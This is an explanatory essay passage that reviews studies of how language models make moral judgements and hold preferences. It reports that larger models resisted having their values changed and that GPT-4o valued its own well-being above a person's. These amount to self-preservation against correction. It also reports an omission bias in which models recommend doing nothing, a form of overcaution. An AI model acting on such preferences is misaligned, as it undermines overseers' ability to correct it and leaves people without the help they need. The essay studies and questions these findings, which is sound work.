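*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared the responses of four models of the time and 285 Americans to 22 dilemmas. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, as in saving water during a drought, the models were more altruistic than people. In moral dilemmas, the models were more likely than people to recommend doing nothing, even when acting might help more people. People also show this omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting, but it was stronger in the models. Most of the models also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

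The team's last experiment suggests where these biases came from. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had both biases strongly, while a version with only pretraining did not. The models' unusual moral judgements may therefore come less from an alien way of reasoning than from developers' efforts to produce answers people approve of.

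In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on a larger set of dilemmas. In one, a friend can kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend is waiting for instructions, and the question is whether to have him do it. In the second, he will do it unless stopped, and the question is whether to stop him. Someone who thinks the deer should die will answer yes to the first question and no to the second, and someone who thinks it should live will do the opposite. Answering no to both means doing nothing, whatever happens to the deer. The table shows how the models answered 218 such pairs.

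| Model | No to both | Yes to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

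A model that answered at random would say no to both questions 25% of the time, so the smaller Gemma's 55% reflects a real tendency. Larger models in the same family showed it less. But doing nothing always means answering "no" in this test, so it can't distinguish omission bias from the habit of saying no that Cheung and colleagues also found. The researchers also chose dilemmas that were likely to reveal the bias. On a random sample of their original dilemmas, models said no to both questions about 17% of the time on average, compared with 30% on the selected ones. They tested mostly older models and no people, so we don't know whether the best current models are still more biased than people.

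These studies score only the verdict, whereas *MoReBench* (2025), by Chiu and colleagues, also scores the reasoning. For this benchmark, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. In a case about an AI chess tutor, for example, the reasoning should include the point that relying on the tutor may weaken students' own thinking and so harm their tournament results. Another model then checked the written reasoning of 14 models against the criteria.

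On average, the models met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about weighing moral considerations against one another. The study's text has 41.5% instead of 48%, and *How LLMs Reason About Morality (Not Like You)* repeats that figure, but it doesn't match the study's results for individual models. Scores barely correlated with performance on tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. That fits the idea that moral reasoning is a separate skill, though smaller models may have scored well partly because they wrote more and so met more criteria.

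The results don't show that models weigh moral considerations worse than people do. On 30 of the dilemmas, the experts' best arguments scored only about 0.54 out of 1. Arguments for opposite conclusions scored about equally, so the criteria don't seem to favour a particular verdict. Models' descriptions of their own reasoning are weaker evidence, because they may not reflect how the models actually reason. All six models questioned in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Six Large Language Models* (Neuman, Coleman and Shah, 2025) described their ethical reasoning as more sophisticated than typical human reasoning.

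### Preferences of their own

Training might also give a model values that nobody chose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, claim that this has already happened. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing on a list of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then looked for a set of utilities, numbers for how much a model values each outcome, that would explain its choices. If outcome x has an average utility of μ_x and a variance of σ_x², the probability of choosing x over y is

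Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The denominator is then 1, so the model should choose A over B 84% of the time, B over C 84% of the time, and A over C 98% of the time. If a model's choices fit this kind of pattern over the whole list, its preferences are coherent. The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

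GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also less willing to have their values changed. Taken at face value, these results mean that models increasingly satisfy a human norm of rationality while holding values that most people would reject. GPT-4o did, however, discount delayed money along the same kind of curve as people do.

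Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of countries but added a neutral option. GPT-4o chose "no preference" for every pair. When they removed the neutral option, unequal preferences returned. A neutral answer might just be the polite one, and a system that allocates scarce vaccines can't always give it. But a preference that disappears as soon as the model can express indifference is weak evidence for an exchange rate of ten lives to one.

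Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether newer models have coherent preferences. For example, a model that prefers a country with moderate protection for free speech to some other outcome should also prefer a country with stronger protection to that outcome. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with 30 other outcomes. A coherent model should never choose a statement less often as it becomes more desirable. GPT-5.4 met this standard in 59% of cases with written reasoning and 41% without, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 80% and 76%. Both models could identify the better version, choosing it at least 98% of the time when they compared two versions directly.

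The standard is strict because a single small dip over the seven versions counts as a failure. Most of the models' choices did follow a rising trend. The standard is also lenient, because a model whose choices never change passes, and Opus's choices changed little as the statements improved. Contrary to what Mazeika and colleagues had found, coherence did not increase steadily with size, and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better than GPT-5.4. Written reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models, but GLM-4.5's score fell from 80% to 71% with it.

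Wording alone can also change what a model appears to prefer. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), a logically equivalent rewording raised the share of responses choosing one option from 4% to 69%. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could affect moral judgements. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that some of 30 models shifted by more than 20 percentage points when the same choice was described differently, while others barely changed.

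People's preferences also depend on wording, as Kahneman and Tversky showed by describing the same outcomes as gains or as losses. But people can be consistent on hard moral questions. *How LLMs Reason About Morality* describes a 2022 study by Guzmán and colleagues in which people decided how many civilians to let die to save soldiers in 21 versions of a wartime dilemma. Their judgements passed formal tests of consistency. Nobody has given people the seven-step comparisons that Ajayi and colleagues gave models, so it is uncertain how much people and models differ. Unstable preferences make a model less likely to pursue one wrong goal everywhere, but they also mean that good answers to one wording don't guarantee good answers to another.

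### Working out what people want

Even a model that aimed only to serve people would have to work out what they want, and their choices are ambiguous evidence. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann explained why in a 2018 paper, *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. Suppose Maria orders tea on three out of four visits to a café, and coffee on the other. She may prefer tea and usually choose well, or she may prefer coffee and usually choose badly.

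A common formula for imperfect choice makes the ambiguity exact. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to

exp(β × R),

where R is how much the person wants the option and β is how well she chooses. Let R be 1 for tea and 0 for coffee, and let β be 1.1. The exponentials are 3 and 1, so Maria orders tea 75% of the time. Now let R be −1 for tea and β be −1.1, which describes someone who wants tea less than coffee and tends to choose what she wants less. The product is 1.1 again, so the probabilities are the same. However many orders the café records, they can't show which description is right.

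Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, even though the second description seems contrived. A realistic account of Maria has to describe both her wants and the mistakes she makes in pursuing them, so it is more complex than an account in which she never makes mistakes and wants to do exactly what she does. To reject the simpler account, an observer needs assumptions that don't come from behaviour, such as that people who say they regret a choice usually mean it. Davidson's linguist similarly had to assume that the speaker was mostly right before she could interpret him.

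Language models have an advantage here because they are trained on a great deal of writing about what people want and regret, but they still get people wrong. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared the predictions of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, with a large set of human decisions. The models predicted that people would choose the option with the highest average payoff more often than they do. Suppose Tom chooses a certain $35 over an 80% chance of $50. The gamble is worth $40 on average, so a model that assumes people maximise their average payoff would wrongly predict that he would gamble. After seeing his choice, the model might infer that Tom thought his chance of winning was below 70%, when he may just dislike risk.

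People also make this mistake about one another. Liu, Geng and colleagues compared the inferences that models and people drew from other people's decisions and found them highly correlated. A model can therefore misread us by reasoning much as we do. For example, if a smoker buys cigarettes every week but says she wants to stop, an assistant that assumes people choose well will keep ordering cigarettes for her.
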